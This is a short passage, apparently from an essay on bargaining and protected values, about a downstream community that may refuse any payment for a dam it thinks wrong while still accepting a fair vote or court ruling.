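Lower may also refuse to bargain. If its people believe damming the river is wrong, they may turn down any sum, the way many respondents in Ghana and Kenya turned down every offer of cash in place of a life. They might still accept the result of a vote or court case they considered fair, even if they went on believing the dam was wrong.
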